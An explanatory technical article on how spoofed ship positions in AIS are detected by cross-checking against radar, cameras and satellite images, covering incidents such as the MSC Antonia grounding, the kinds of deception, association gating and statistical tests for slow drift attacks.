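# Checking AIS, radar and camera contacts against one another to detect spoofed ships

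## How ships are tracked, and how the tracking is deceived

Coastguards, port controllers, navies and ships' bridge officers track nearby vessels using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. They also detect ships directly with radar, cameras and satellites, and an object detected this way is called a contact. Sending false AIS messages is called AIS spoofing. Because spoofing is easy, surveillance systems compare AIS reports with contacts, often using machine learning. If a ship reports a position where a sensor should detect it but finds nothing, the report may be false. The comparison fails when the same attacker or fault has also misled the sensors.

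The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025 while its AIS reports placed it somewhere else. The 304-metre ship was sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. It struck near the Eliza Shoals, about 20 nautical miles northwest of Jeddah, according to the claims firm WK Webster (2025). The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) describes a warning issued the day before by UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which passes security warnings to merchant ships. UKMTO had warned of interference lasting up to several hours with navigation systems between Jeddah and Port Sudan.

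The MSC Antonia's AIS reports jumped over large distances. One put the ship about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025). Others showed it aground far to the south, and early news coverage repeated the error. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* placed the grounding about 100 nautical miles from Jeddah. Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company with a satellite image of the ship from that morning, found that the persistent AIS positions lay in one small area. It attributed the stray southern positions to interference with satellite navigation (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025).

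Ships get the position they report from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive, and those signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver loses its position. GNSS spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver computes a false position and shows no sign of a fault. Pole Star's analyst called the *Antonia* incident jamming, but he described fake signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, which is spoofing.

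According to a researcher's account in Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the MSC Antonia appeared to its crew to have jumped hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction. A jump that large is hard to miss, and the tracking data do not explain why the ship still ran onto a shoal. Tracking companies attributed the grounding to spoofing, but MSC, the operator, had not publicly confirmed this when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

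*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) later provided stronger evidence that the cause lay outside the ship. Using worldwide AIS records from the winter of 2024–25, it reports that in January 2025 ships near Port Sudan jumped onto straight false tracks at the same latitude as the *Antonia*'s, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre on the ground. The bulk carrier *Charmous* did so on 21 January, and at least 11 other vessels within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times, which a defect aboard one container ship could not have caused.

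The salvage took more than five weeks. Lloyd's List's *MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time* reports that satellite imagery showed a ship of the same size at a berth in Jeddah on 16 June, and that clean AIS data showed the *Antonia* leaving on 19 June. The ship later made around 18 knots, which Lloyd's List took as a sign that it had suffered no significant damage. Raymaker and colleagues put the costs of salvage, recovery and disruption in the millions of dollars. On 21 May EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea, recommended that ships there consider fixing their position by traditional, non-electronic means, and in October UKMTO (2025) gave similar advice for the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. That means taking bearings on landmarks and lights and checking them against the electronic chart.

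### What AIS sends, and why nobody can verify it

An AIS set connects a VHF radio to a GNSS receiver and to instruments such as the ship's gyrocompass. A large ship under way broadcasts its position, course, speed and heading every 2 to 10 seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning. At anchor, it broadcasts them every three minutes. Every six minutes it also sends details that rarely change, such as its name, dimensions and destination. A nine-digit number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), links the ship's messages. A ship at 12 knots moves about 60 metres in ten seconds, so a receiver within range sees a genuine AIS track as nearly continuous. The range between ships is about 20 to 30 nautical miles, and satellites pick up the same broadcasts far out at sea.

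The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, requires AIS on all ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships above 500 on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. European Union rules extend the requirement to fishing vessels over 15 metres, according to *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review. Small commercial boats and cruising yachts need not carry AIS, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS)* by the RYA, Britain's boating association, and warships are exempt. As a result, a radar or camera contact with no matching AIS report is often a small boat that is not required to carry the system.

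Engineers designed AIS in the 1990s to prevent collisions, and security was not a priority. Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, list four protections that the protocol lacks. It does not check validity, so a receiver accepts the latitude and longitude in a message as correct even if they are in a desert. It does not check timing, so a recording of an old voyage can pass for a live one. It does not authenticate senders, so anyone who can transmit AIS messages can use any ship's identity. And because messages carry no signature, a receiver cannot tell whether somebody has altered the content. They illustrate the result with a chart display of the sea off Daytona Beach, Florida, in April 2024. Two of the vessels on it, out of about a dozen, were replays of ships that had been there in early 2021, and nothing on the display distinguished them from the others.

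The International Telecommunication Union, which maintains the AIS standard, approved a new edition, *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), on 19 February 2026. The two significant changes listed in a U.S. Coast Guard meeting summary, an end to the channel management requirements and a shorter message for navigation aids such as buoys, do not concern authentication. The lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland have built an add-on, described by IALA, the international body for aids to navigation, that sends a digital signature after each message without disrupting existing equipment. The signature would stop a stranger from using another ship's identity, but it would not prevent a ship from reporting a false position computed by its own receiver. The *Antonia* would have signed its wrong reports too.

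### What radar, cameras and satellites measure

Radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and successive sweeps give its course and speed. Radar measures distance more precisely than bearing. At ten nautical miles, a one-degree error in bearing shifts a contact sideways by about 320 metres. Radar doesn't identify a ship by name and gives only a rough idea of its size.

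A radar's range depends mostly on the heights of its antenna and its target, because the pulses travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. Raymaker and colleagues, who were estimating the area an interfering transmitter could affect, give the line-of-sight distance in kilometres as roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), with both heights in metres. By this formula, a ship's radar 30 metres above the water could reach a vessel whose superstructure rises 20 metres at about 41 kilometres (22 nautical miles), and a boat 2 metres high at about 28 kilometres. A coastal radar on a 100-metre hill could reach the larger vessel at about 60 kilometres. These are upper limits. A small wooden or fibreglass boat reflects so little energy that its echo is lost in the background long before the boat passes the horizon, and echoes from waves and heavy rain can hide a real contact. Headlands,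 large ships and the masts or container stacks of the ship carrying the radar also block the pulses, and two vessels close together may appear as a single contact.

A camera measures direction very precisely but distance poorly. Its images may be enough to tell a tanker from a trawler or, at close range, to read the name on the stern. A single camera can estimate distance from how far below the horizon a ship's waterline appears, but the error grows with the square of the distance. If the camera is 20 metres above the sea and its tilt is wrong by a twentieth of a degree, the estimate is off by about 175 metres for a ship 2 kilometres away and about 700 metres for one 4 kilometres away. An ordinary camera needs daylight and clear air. A thermal camera works at night because it records heat, but fog and heavy rain degrade its images too, and they lose contrast when the hull and sea are at similar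 temperatures.

Far from the coast, only aircraft and satellites can observe a reported position. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes gathered along the path of the satellite or aircraft, by day or night and through cloud. A steel hull shows up as a bright patch on darker water. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites, whose images are free to use, usually cover a strip about 250 kilometres wide with a resolution on the order of 5 by 20 metres, which is more than enough to detect a tanker but marginal for a small fishing boat. Strong wind roughens the sea and makes it brighter in the image, which hides small vessels. SAR can also show a moving ship several hundred metres from its true position, because the processing uses the frequency shift of an object's echo to work out where it lies along the satellite's path, and a ship's own motion towards or away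 from the satellite adds to that shift.

Analysts can recognise a ship by its deck layout in an optical satellite photograph if the picture is sharp enough, but optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Radar and optical satellites both capture only single moments, and days may pass between two images of the same piece of sea, leaving a ship time to act unobserved. Kessler and Zorri point out that a false track exposed a week later may already have caused the confusion its maker wanted.

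### How software turns pictures into contacts

Older software finds ships in radar and satellite images with a threshold, marking any spot that is much brighter than its surroundings. Learned detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of images in which people have marked the ships. For each object it detects in a new image, the network returns an outline box, a class ("cargo ship", "sailing boat") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets the score above which an object counts as a contact. Lowering it catches more small or distant ships but also counts more waves and buoys as contacts. The score measures how strongly the network responds to the image, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten unless someone has tested it and adjusted the scale.

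Software then has to combine the contacts with the AIS reports. A ship's radar and cameras measure everything relative to the vessel that carries them, known as own ship, so the software needs own ship's position and heading to place a contact on the chart. Statistical methods follow each object over time. The most common is the Kalman filter, which predicts a ship's position from its last position and velocity, then estimates a point between the prediction and the next measurement, closer to whichever is less uncertain. Raymaker and colleagues ran a Kalman filter over AIS data alone and flagged any report more than 5 kilometres from its predicted position. Other systems train a neural network on the combined data to learn how radar echoes, images and AIS reports of the same ship tend to agree.

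Errors in these steps affect every later step. If a detector misses a ship, the software has an AIS report with no matching contact, just as it would if the report were false.

### The kinds of deception

Navigation satellites send signals, a ship's receiver computes a position from them, an AIS set broadcasts that position under an identity, and shore stations, satellites and data companies collect the broadcasts into the feed that watchers see. Raymaker and colleagues use this sequence to sort the possible causes of a strange track. It also works for separating the kinds of deception, since each enters at a different step.

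GNSS spoofing of an honest ship corrupts its position before AIS transmits it. An attacker sends counterfeit navigation signals that overpower the real ones, the ship's receiver computes a false position, and the AIS set broadcasts it. The false position deceives the crew as well as anyone tracking the ship. The result is a displaced report, in which a real ship gives a position where it is not. Because the signals reach every receiver in the area, many ships appear to move at once, often in the same pattern. The cruise ship *Astoria Grande* appeared to sail in circles off Sochi while on its ordinary route between Sochi, Istanbul and Trabzon. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that ships near the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to head in straight lines for the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Such interference is common. In little more than two months of data, Raymaker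 and colleagues identified 31 persistent zones of anomalous positions, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22.

A ship can also falsify its own position. Its receiver works properly and the crew know where they are, but its AIS set broadcasts a different position. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes how the tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded on 10 December 2025, was involved in both kinds of deception within a day. For half an hour on the afternoon of 5 July 2025, outside interference made its reported positions form a circle around an Iranian oil terminal. A few hours later, its track began to show movements that no real tanker would make. A Sentinel-1 radar image taken at 02:39 UTC the next morning showed no vessel at the *Skipper*'s reported position, although a 333-metre ship should have been clearly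 visible. On 8 July, according to the tracking service TankerTrackers, the ship was at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal, while its AIS reports showed it heading for the northwest of the Gulf.

The radar image shows that the report was false. SkyTruth infers from the unnatural track and the place where the ship turned up that the crew "very likely" falsified it on purpose. Other ships nearby can also provide evidence. When the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* reported positions on land near Vladivostok, Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships on the same route at the time showed no such errors, which suggests that the source was the ship itself rather than something regional. The method is rough, and their count of sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their positions ranged from 16 to 215, depending on how strictly they counted.

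A ship that borrows another's identity may still report its true position. A vessel with a bad record broadcasts the name and MMSI of one with a clean record, or takes over a number that another ship used before. Radar then finds a ship at the reported position, so checking only that a ship is there will not expose the deception. That takes evidence of which ship it is, such as a photograph, a hull length that does not fit the reported dimensions, or a second ship broadcasting the same number somewhere else. Raymaker and colleagues looked for numbers whose name, call sign or flag changed over time, but they note that an analyst may still be unable to tell whether a sanctioned ship is hiding or somebody else is impersonating it.

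A phantom ship appears on one or more sensors although no ship is there. The simplest kind exists only in AIS reports. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Photographs taken at the time showed both moored at Odesa, as Kessler and Zorri recount. In another case false tracks placed the carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships in St George's Channel, between Ireland and Wales, but analysts found none of them in satellite images of the area. In both cases the phantoms used the identities of real ships. Warships often don't transmit AIS, so the real ship may send no report that contradicts the false one.

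A ship's track on a website looks the same whether it came from radio messages or was inserted into the data on its way to the website. Someone who tampers with the data feed in this way can also move or delete genuine reports. Ships and shore stations that receive AIS by radio are unaffected, so a receiver outside the feed will show something different from the website. If the false messages were sent by radio, all receivers in range will show the same false track, and only a sensor that does not depend on AIS, such as radar or a camera, can expose it.

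Radar and cameras can also be deceived. An attacker can create false radar contacts by transmitting signals that imitate echoes, or by using malicious software to add objects to the radar picture without any transmission. False contacts also arise innocently, from reflections off the ship's own structure or a nearby bridge. An attacker can alter an image so that a learned detector misses a ship, misclassifies it, or finds one in empty water. The alteration may be in the scene, such as a pattern fixed to a hull, or in the digital image after the camera has taken it. A person looking at the same image may notice nothing wrong with it but may still see the ship that the detector missed, which is a reason to keep the original images for review.

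### How many sensors agree, and ships that go silent

How hard a deception is to uncover depends little on the number of false ships. Kessler and Zorri observe that anyone who can invent one AIS ship can as easily invent a fleet. If fifty phantoms appear only in AIS, a single radar with a clear view of the area can expose them all in a few sweeps. One phantom that appears in AIS, on radar and in a camera image at the same place is a far more serious problem, because the sensors seem to confirm one another. Coordinated spoofing means deceiving two or more kinds of sensor so that they agree on the same false picture. The mass displacement of ships' reported positions near Port Sudan was therefore not coordinated spoofing, however many ships it affected, because their radar echoes stayed where the ships were.

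Ships that switch AIS off produce the opposite mismatch, a radar or camera contact with no AIS report. This is a cruder way to hide than falsifying a position, and Raymaker and colleagues explain that tankers in sanctioned trades have moved away from it because insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships treat a long silence as a warning sign, whereas a false track keeps the record looking complete. The false track only has to deceive distant observers who depend on satellite AIS, since anyone nearby can see the ship. Silence is also ambiguous, because equipment fails, satellites miss messages in crowded waters, and some ships go quiet for their own protection. The *Antonia* has two gaps in its AIS record between 20 and 26 June 2025, after which it reappeared in the Indian Ocean. Lloyd's List concluded that during one of the gaps it had passed through the Bab el Mandeb strait, where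 Houthi forces had been attacking merchant ships.

The table lists each deception with the evidence that would contradict it, provided that the sensor covers the right place at the right time and the attacker has not compromised that sensor too.

| Deception | What the watcher receives | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing of an honest ship | Displaced reports, usually from many ships at once | Radar or camera contacts at the true positions; a SAR or optical image; on board, bearings on landmarks |
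| A ship that falsifies its own position | One displaced report while neighbours report normally | SAR or optical image with no ship at the reported position; radar or camera near the true one |
| Borrowed identity | A true position under another ship's name | Camera or sharp satellite image; SAR length that does not fit the reported dimensions |
| Phantom ship sent over AIS | A report with no ship at that position | Radar, camera, SAR or optical satellite covering the position |
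| Tampering with a data feed | False, altered or missing reports on the screens that use the feed | An AIS receiver outside the feed; radar |
| False radar contact | An echo with no ship behind it | Camera; a second radar in another place; SAR |
| Image altered to fool a detector | A missed, misclassified or invented ship | Radar; for a hidden ship, its own AIS report |
| Coordinated spoofing | The same false ship in two or more kinds of sensor | Any sensor that the attacker has not reached |

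## Deciding whether a report and a contact are the same ship

Before using a radar contact to check an AIS report, software or a watchkeeper has to decide which report the contact belongs with, a step called association. Radar doesn't identify ships, so this decision is based mainly on position and motion. Wrongly pairing a phantom ship's report with the echo of a passing fishing boat makes the phantom look genuine. Failing to pair an accurate report with the ship's own echo makes it look as if the ship sent a false position.

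### Putting the two measurements side by side

To compare a radar contact with a reported latitude and longitude, the software adds own ship's heading to the antenna's angle to get a compass bearing. It then converts distance and bearing into metres east (distance × sine of the bearing) and metres north (distance × cosine of the bearing), and adds own ship's position. A heading error of half a degree rotates the whole radar picture around own ship, so a contact at 5 kilometres appears 44 metres to one side of its true position. An error in own ship's GNSS position shifts every contact by the same distance in the same direction.

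The two systems also measure different points on the same vessel. AIS gives the position of the GNSS antenna, often above the bridge, while the strongest echo comes from whichever part of the hull reflects best towards the radar. On a 300-metre container ship, these points can be more than 100 metres apart. A ship's AIS messages include the distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides, so the software can shift the reported position to the middle of the hull if the crew entered them correctly.

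Next, the software moves the report and the contact to a common time. Suppose the latest report from a ship at 12 knots is eight seconds old when the radar beam sweeps across it. The ship has travelled about 50 metres in that time, so the software moves the reported position forward using the reported course and speed. This prediction adds uncertainty. If the speed is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is off by 4 metres after eight seconds and by 150 metres after five minutes. The larger error matters when a satellite has missed several messages.

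A gap of 100 metres between report and contact means little if the radar's error at that distance is 200 metres, and a great deal if it is 20. The software therefore divides the gap by the error it expects. With the gap split into a part along the radar's line of sight (range) and a part across it, the normalised distance d is:

d² = (range offset)² / (σ²AIS + σ²radar, range) + (cross offset)² / (σ²AIS + σ²radar, across)

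Each σ is a standard deviation, the typical size of an error, and the squares add because the errors of the two systems are independent. The software may pair the two items only if d² is no larger than a limit called the gate. If the errors follow bell curves with these standard deviations, d² for a genuine pair exceeds a value g with probability e^(−g/2), so 99% of genuine pairs fall within a gate of 9.21.

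Suppose the AIS error is 10 metres in every direction and the radar error is 30 metres in range and 44 metres across (half a degree at 5 kilometres). The denominators are 10² + 30² = 1,000 and 10² + 44² = 2,036. An offset of 60 metres in range and 90 metres across gives a score of 3,600/1,000 + 8,100/2,036, or about 7.6, so the pair passes. An offset of 60 metres in range and 150 metres across gives about 14.7, so the pair fails.

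A narrower gate rejects more genuine pairs, and a wider one accepts more false reports. A 95% gate, at 5.99, would have rejected the pair that scored 7.6. Even with a 99% gate, a coastal station following 200 ships will reject on average two genuine pairs on every sweep, so a system should require several failures in a short period before it separates a report from its contact. Any false report that stays inside the gate passes as a true one, and the gate widens as the radar's accuracy falls. In the example, the gate is an ellipse that reaches 96 metres from the contact along the radar's line of sight and 137 metres at right angles to it. At 20 kilometres, the same half-degree error increases the second distance to about 530 metres. Ships' radars may be less accurate than this. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) performance standard requires them to measure a target's bearing only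 to within 2 degrees, which is 175 metres at 5 kilometres.

Most systems compare course and speed as well as position, so that a report does not match a contact that is in the right place but moving the other way. With four quantities instead of two, the 99% gate is 13.28. In general, d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of differences and S is the matrix of their expected variances and covariances. Several of the tests described below use the same expression with different quantities in ν.

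### When several ships compete

In a shipping lane, one contact may lie inside the gates of several reports. Suppose two ships sail close together and the radar shows two contacts. Measured along a line in units of the expected error, report A is at 0 and report B at 2.5, while contact 1 is at 1 and contact 2 at −2. The closest pair is A and contact 1, with a score (the squared distance) of 1. If the software accepts that pair first, only contact 2 is left for B, and their score of 20.25 is too high for a match. Report B then looks false although it is genuine, and contact 2 looks like a ship with its AIS switched off.

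Pairing A with contact 2 (score 4) and B with contact 1 (score 2.25) puts both reports inside the gate. Software finds this solution by minimising the total score over all the pairs. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, does this without trying every combination. Other methods keep several possible pairings and drop the ones that later sweeps make unlikely, or update each ship's track with a weighted average of all the contacts in its gate.

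Minimising the total can help a spoofer, because it favours solutions that leave nothing unmatched. Suppose someone reports a phantom ship near a small boat that carries no AIS. No other report fits the boat's echo, so the software assigns the echo to the phantom. Position alone cannot reveal the mistake, but a 12-metre boat returns a much weaker echo than the 200-metre tanker in the report would, and the two probably won't stay on the same course for long.

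Learned association can use such differences. A neural network trained on many matched and unmatched pairs scores each new pair based on the strength and length of the echo, the type of vessel in a camera image, the recent history of both tracks and the arrangement of neighbouring ships. The software then uses these scores instead of d² in the assignment step. This helps most in crowded water, where a tug and a barge may lie inside each other's gates for an hour and only their size and movements distinguish them. If the system uses a camera, the software must also find where in the image each radar contact should appear, as DFCR, a University of Plymouth method described later, does.

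Learned matchers have their own weaknesses in detecting false reports. Developers often label the training pairs using AIS itself, assuming the reports are true, so the network may see few examples of a false report next to a real ship. It may also learn to tolerate position offsets that were harmless in the training data. A fixed limit on the position difference, applied before the network scores a pair, prevents it from matching a convincing description to a ship in the wrong place.

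### Moving ships in satellite radar images

The software must also correct for the displacement that a ship's own motion causes in a SAR image. Suppose a satellite flying at speed V passes a stationary object at distance R. While the object is a distance x ahead, the satellite approaches it at about V·x/R, which slightly raises the frequency of the echo. This frequency shift is zero when the satellite is level with the object and negative afterwards. The processing places the object at the point along the satellite's path where the frequency shift is zero.

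If a ship is itself approaching the satellite at speed v, the gap closes at V·x/R + v. This total reaches zero only after the satellite has passed the ship, and the processing places the ship too far along the satellite's path by

Δ = R·v / V.

A ship moving away from the satellite appears too far back along the satellite's track. For Sentinel-1, the distance to the ship (R) is roughly 850 kilometres and the satellite's speed (V) is about 7.5 kilometres per second, so each metre per second of speed along the line of sight shifts the ship by about 113 metres. If a ship sails at 12 knots (6.2 metres per second) directly towards the satellite's ground track, and the satellite views it at about 39 degrees from the vertical, 63% of the ship's speed, or 3.9 metres per second, is along the line of sight. The ship then appears about 440 metres from its true position. A ship sailing parallel to the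 satellite's path is hardly displaced, though its image may blur.

Without a correction, a ship that reports its position truthfully would look like one with a displaced report, and in a busy lane its bright patch might land on a neighbour's reported position. The software therefore predicts the ship's position at the moment of the image, calculates the shift from its reported course and speed, and applies the gate at the shifted position. This correction depends on the report being accurate. If a crew reports that their ship is at anchor while it is doing 12 knots on that course, the contact will appear 440 metres from the ship's true position, and the software will have applied no shift.

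The ship's wake provides a check that doesn't depend on AIS. The water in the wake hardly moves, so the wake appears roughly where the ship really passed, while the ship appears beside it. An analyst can measure the gap between them and calculate how fast the ship was moving towards or away from the satellite.

### Adding up evidence that a report is displaced

A gate tests each sweep separately, so a report that stays 50 metres from its contact may pass for hours. *Detection of malicious AIS position spoofing by exploiting radar information* (Katsilieris, Braca and Coraluppi, 2013) instead describes a test that can accumulate evidence to decide between the null hypothesis that the AIS data are trustworthy and the alternative that they are spoofed. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the radar measurements if the reports are false to their probability if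 the reports are true.

Katsilieris and colleagues use a sequential test, which adds each new measurement to a running total and can reach a decision as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a ship's report is false, its true position isn't known in advance, so there is no single probability to put in the top half of the ratio. Their test is therefore also generalised, meaning it uses whatever value of the unknown fits the measurements best. They compared it with the ideally optimal solution on both real and simulated data.

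Suppose, in a simplified one-dimensional case, that radar and AIS differ by x₁, x₂ and so on over n sweeps, each with an error of σ. The differences scatter around zero if the report is true and around some unknown offset if it is false. The best estimate of that offset is their average, x̄, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of n·x̄²/(2σ²). Twice this value is the normalised distance of the average, with the expected variance reduced from σ² to σ²/n. The score of a steady offset therefore grows in proportion to the number of sweeps.

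With the errors assumed earlier, an offset of 20 metres in range and 30 metres across scores 0.84 on a single sweep, far inside the gate of 9.21. Averaged over 11 sweeps, it scores about 9.3, and the system is slightly more likely than not to detect it. After 32 sweeps, which take 80 seconds on a radar that turns once every 2.5 seconds, the score is about 27 and the chance of detection is above 98%. Detection takes longer in practice because successive errors aren't independent. The strongest reflection may stay on one part of the hull for many sweeps, and a GNSS error changes over minutes.

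Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same on every sweep. The IMO standard allows the radar picture to be out of line with the ship's heading by up to half a degree, which is enough to shift a contact at 5 kilometres sideways by 44 metres. With that shift, a ship reporting its true position would add 0.95 to its score on each sweep and fail the test after about ten. Operators therefore have to measure the misalignment and subtract it before averaging, and any error left over limits how small an offset they can detect. If the leftover error is 20 metres, the expected error across the beam after n sweeps is √(2,036/n + 400) metres, which is 49 after one sweep, 20.5 after a hundred, and never below 20. An offset across the beam of less than about 60 metres would probably pass however many sweeps were averaged.

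Comparing radar contacts with the AIS reports of many passing ships can measure the misalignment, but only if most of those reports are true. If regional interference has moved them all in the same direction, as it did near Port Sudan, the calibration will subtract part of the false shift as if it were radar error. A lighthouse or breakwater with a surveyed position is a safer reference. The pattern of the offsets also helps distinguish the two causes, since a rotated radar picture produces errors that grow with distance from the antenna, while a uniform displacement of the reports is the same at every distance.

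### When a ship leaves its route and hides the detour

Far from shore, a watcher may have only a few contacts over many hours, too few to average. d'Afflisio, Braca and Willett (2021), in *Malicious AIS Spoofing and Abnormal Stealth Deviations*, extended the statistical approach to this case by adding knowledge of the route that the ship is expected to follow. They considered a ship that should sail around a forbidden area, and compared three sets of velocities: those of the planned route (v₀), those that the AIS reports imply (v_A), and the ship's real ones (v_R). There are four hypotheses:

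- The ship keeps to its route and reports truthfully (v_A = v_R = v₀).
- The ship leaves its route and reports truthfully (v_A = v_R ≠ v₀).
- The ship leaves its route and reports a false track (v_A ≠ v_R ≠ v₀).
- The ship keeps to its route but reports a different track (v_A ≠ v_R = v₀), perhaps to conceal a meeting with another vessel nearby.

To predict where the ship should be hours later, they used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a model in which velocity varies at random but keeps returning to a long-run average, much as a ship returns to its planned speed after a disturbance. *Detecting Anomalous Deviations from Standard Maritime Routes Using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, an earlier paper by d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues, explains that under the common assumption of nearly constant velocity, uncertainty about the ship's position grows faster, so a detour stands out less.

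One test checks for spoofing by estimating φ = v_A − v_R from all the AIS and radar measurements and calculating φ̂ᵀC⁻¹φ̂, where φ̂ is the estimate and C describes its uncertainty. The gate uses the same expression, but with a difference in position instead of velocity. If the result exceeds a threshold, the test declares the reports false. A similar test checks for a detour by comparing the ship's real velocities with the planned ones. The two results together determine which of the four hypotheses to accept. The method needs radar or some other trusted measurement, because AIS reports alone can't distinguish a false track from a real change of course.

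The paper also tests a different method, which fits all four hypotheses to the data and chooses the best fit after a penalty for complexity. The penalty is needed because a hypothesis with more unknowns always fits at least as well as one with fewer. Two of the penalty rules, Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian (BIC), come from general statistics.

d'Afflisio (2022), in *Maritime anomaly detection based on statistical methodologies*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the work, gives the simulated results, with 10,000 trials for each hypothesis. In the basic scenario the ship sends four AIS messages in 12 hours and a radar supplies two trusted contacts, with position errors of 50 metres. The paired tests chose the right hypothesis in more than 99.9% of trials, BIC in about 99.7% and AIC in about 97%. The near-perfect figure for the paired tests depended on thresholds chosen with knowledge of how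 far the simulated ship had strayed, which a real watcher would not have. When d'Afflisio varied the number and timing of the contacts and used an ordinary 1% false-alarm rate instead, accuracy dropped sharply with thin data. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| AIS messages | Radar contacts | Paired tests | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 34% | 64% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 59% | 85% | 80% |
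| 5 | 3 | 94% | 97% | 95% |

AIC did worse with four messages and three radar contacts than in the basic scenario with four messages and two contacts, which suggests that the timing of contacts matters as well as their number. The false track became easier to detect the longer the deception went on. The thesis measures this with a "spoofing distance", the separation between the true and false tracks relative to the uncertainty. This distance rose from 18.7 over 10 hours to 124.9 over 20 hours.

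These results assume that the radar contacts are trustworthy and that the software has already matched them to the right ship. An attacker could break both assumptions. The earlier paper by d'Afflisio and colleagues neglects matching errors on the ground that ships rarely come close together in the open sea. Someone trying to hide a detour in busy waters has more chances to exploit a wrong match, and the simulations don't measure how much that would reduce accuracy.

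### A drift slow enough to pass as current

A false position that starts at the ship's true one and moves away slowly is harder to catch than a sudden jump. When the *MSC Antonia*'s position jumped hundreds of miles, any gate would have rejected it. If an outside attacker deceives a ship's receiver into showing a slow drift, the crew will see the ship apparently sliding off its route, assume a current, and correct the course. The reported track then stays close to the plan while the real ship moves away from it. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) note that false drifts often resemble the effects of current or wind.

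*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, analyses whether a ship's own instruments could reveal such signals. The detector in the paper compares the GNSS position with one calculated by dead reckoning. A Kalman filter predicts the next position from compass heading, speed through the water and an estimate of the current, which it assumes changes slowly. The difference between the GNSS position and the prediction is the innovation, ν, and its covariance is S. The detector raises an alarm if νᵀS⁻¹ν is above a threshold. This test has the same form as the association gate but uses no radar data.

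If the tests come every few seconds, the false position moves so little between them that the change looks like noise, and the filter gradually absorbs the drift into its estimate of the current. If they come hours apart, the ship may reach danger between them. Bhatti and Humphreys looked for the interval that gives the lowest risk against the worst drift speed, allowing one false alarm a month. For a ship that must stay within 3 kilometres of its route, it was about 100 minutes. Even at that interval, the worst drift had a 67% chance of taking the ship past the limit before an alarm. With a limit of 400 metres or less the chance was above 90%, and with 7 kilometres or more it was close to zero.

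In a June 2013 test aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing in the Mediterranean, counterfeit GPS signals made the yacht appear to slide sideways at half a metre per second, then at 2 metres per second once it was 200 metres off its track. The captain, who was cooperating with the test, steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the route. The displayed position stayed close to the route, but the yacht ended up on a parallel track about 700 metres away.

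Afterwards, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the logged data through their detector from five different starting times, testing every 250 seconds. The detector missed the slow stage every time. In the faster stage, it raised the alarm before the yacht was 700 metres off track in four of the five runs. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a steady 15 knots, which makes the experiment a weaker test of the detector than of the deception. They doubted that any detector using only a GNSS receiver and a ship's standard navigation instruments would catch a subtle attack in time.

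A shore radar is better able to detect the deception than the ship's instruments, because it measures the ship's position instead of inferring it from speed and heading. At the slower of the two drift speeds, half a metre per second, the gap between a deceived ship's report and its contact grows by 30 metres a minute. With the errors assumed earlier, a sideways gap would leave the gate in under five minutes at 5 kilometres from the radar and in about 18 minutes at 20 kilometres. Comparing courses would add little. For a ship making 15 knots, a sideways drift at that speed changes the course by only 3.7 degrees, and the IMO standard allows a ship's radar an error of 5 degrees in a target's true course after three minutes of steady tracking.

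### What a matched pair looks like on the bridge

Under the IMO standard, when an AIS report and a tracked radar target meet the association criteria, the radar display treats them as one ship and by default shows the ship's officers the AIS symbol and data. Officers may change the default to radar. According to *IMO Performance Standard for RADAR*, the IMO adopted the standard on 6 December 2004, and it applies to radars installed from 1 July 2008.

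The default is practical because AIS supplies a name and is usually more accurate than radar. However, a false report close enough to a real ship replaces the radar's measurement in the symbol and in the figures beside it, including the predicted distance and time of closest approach. The raw echo normally stays on the screen, so an attentive officer may notice that the symbol is slightly off the echo, but the display gives no warning because the software has treated the small discrepancy as a match.

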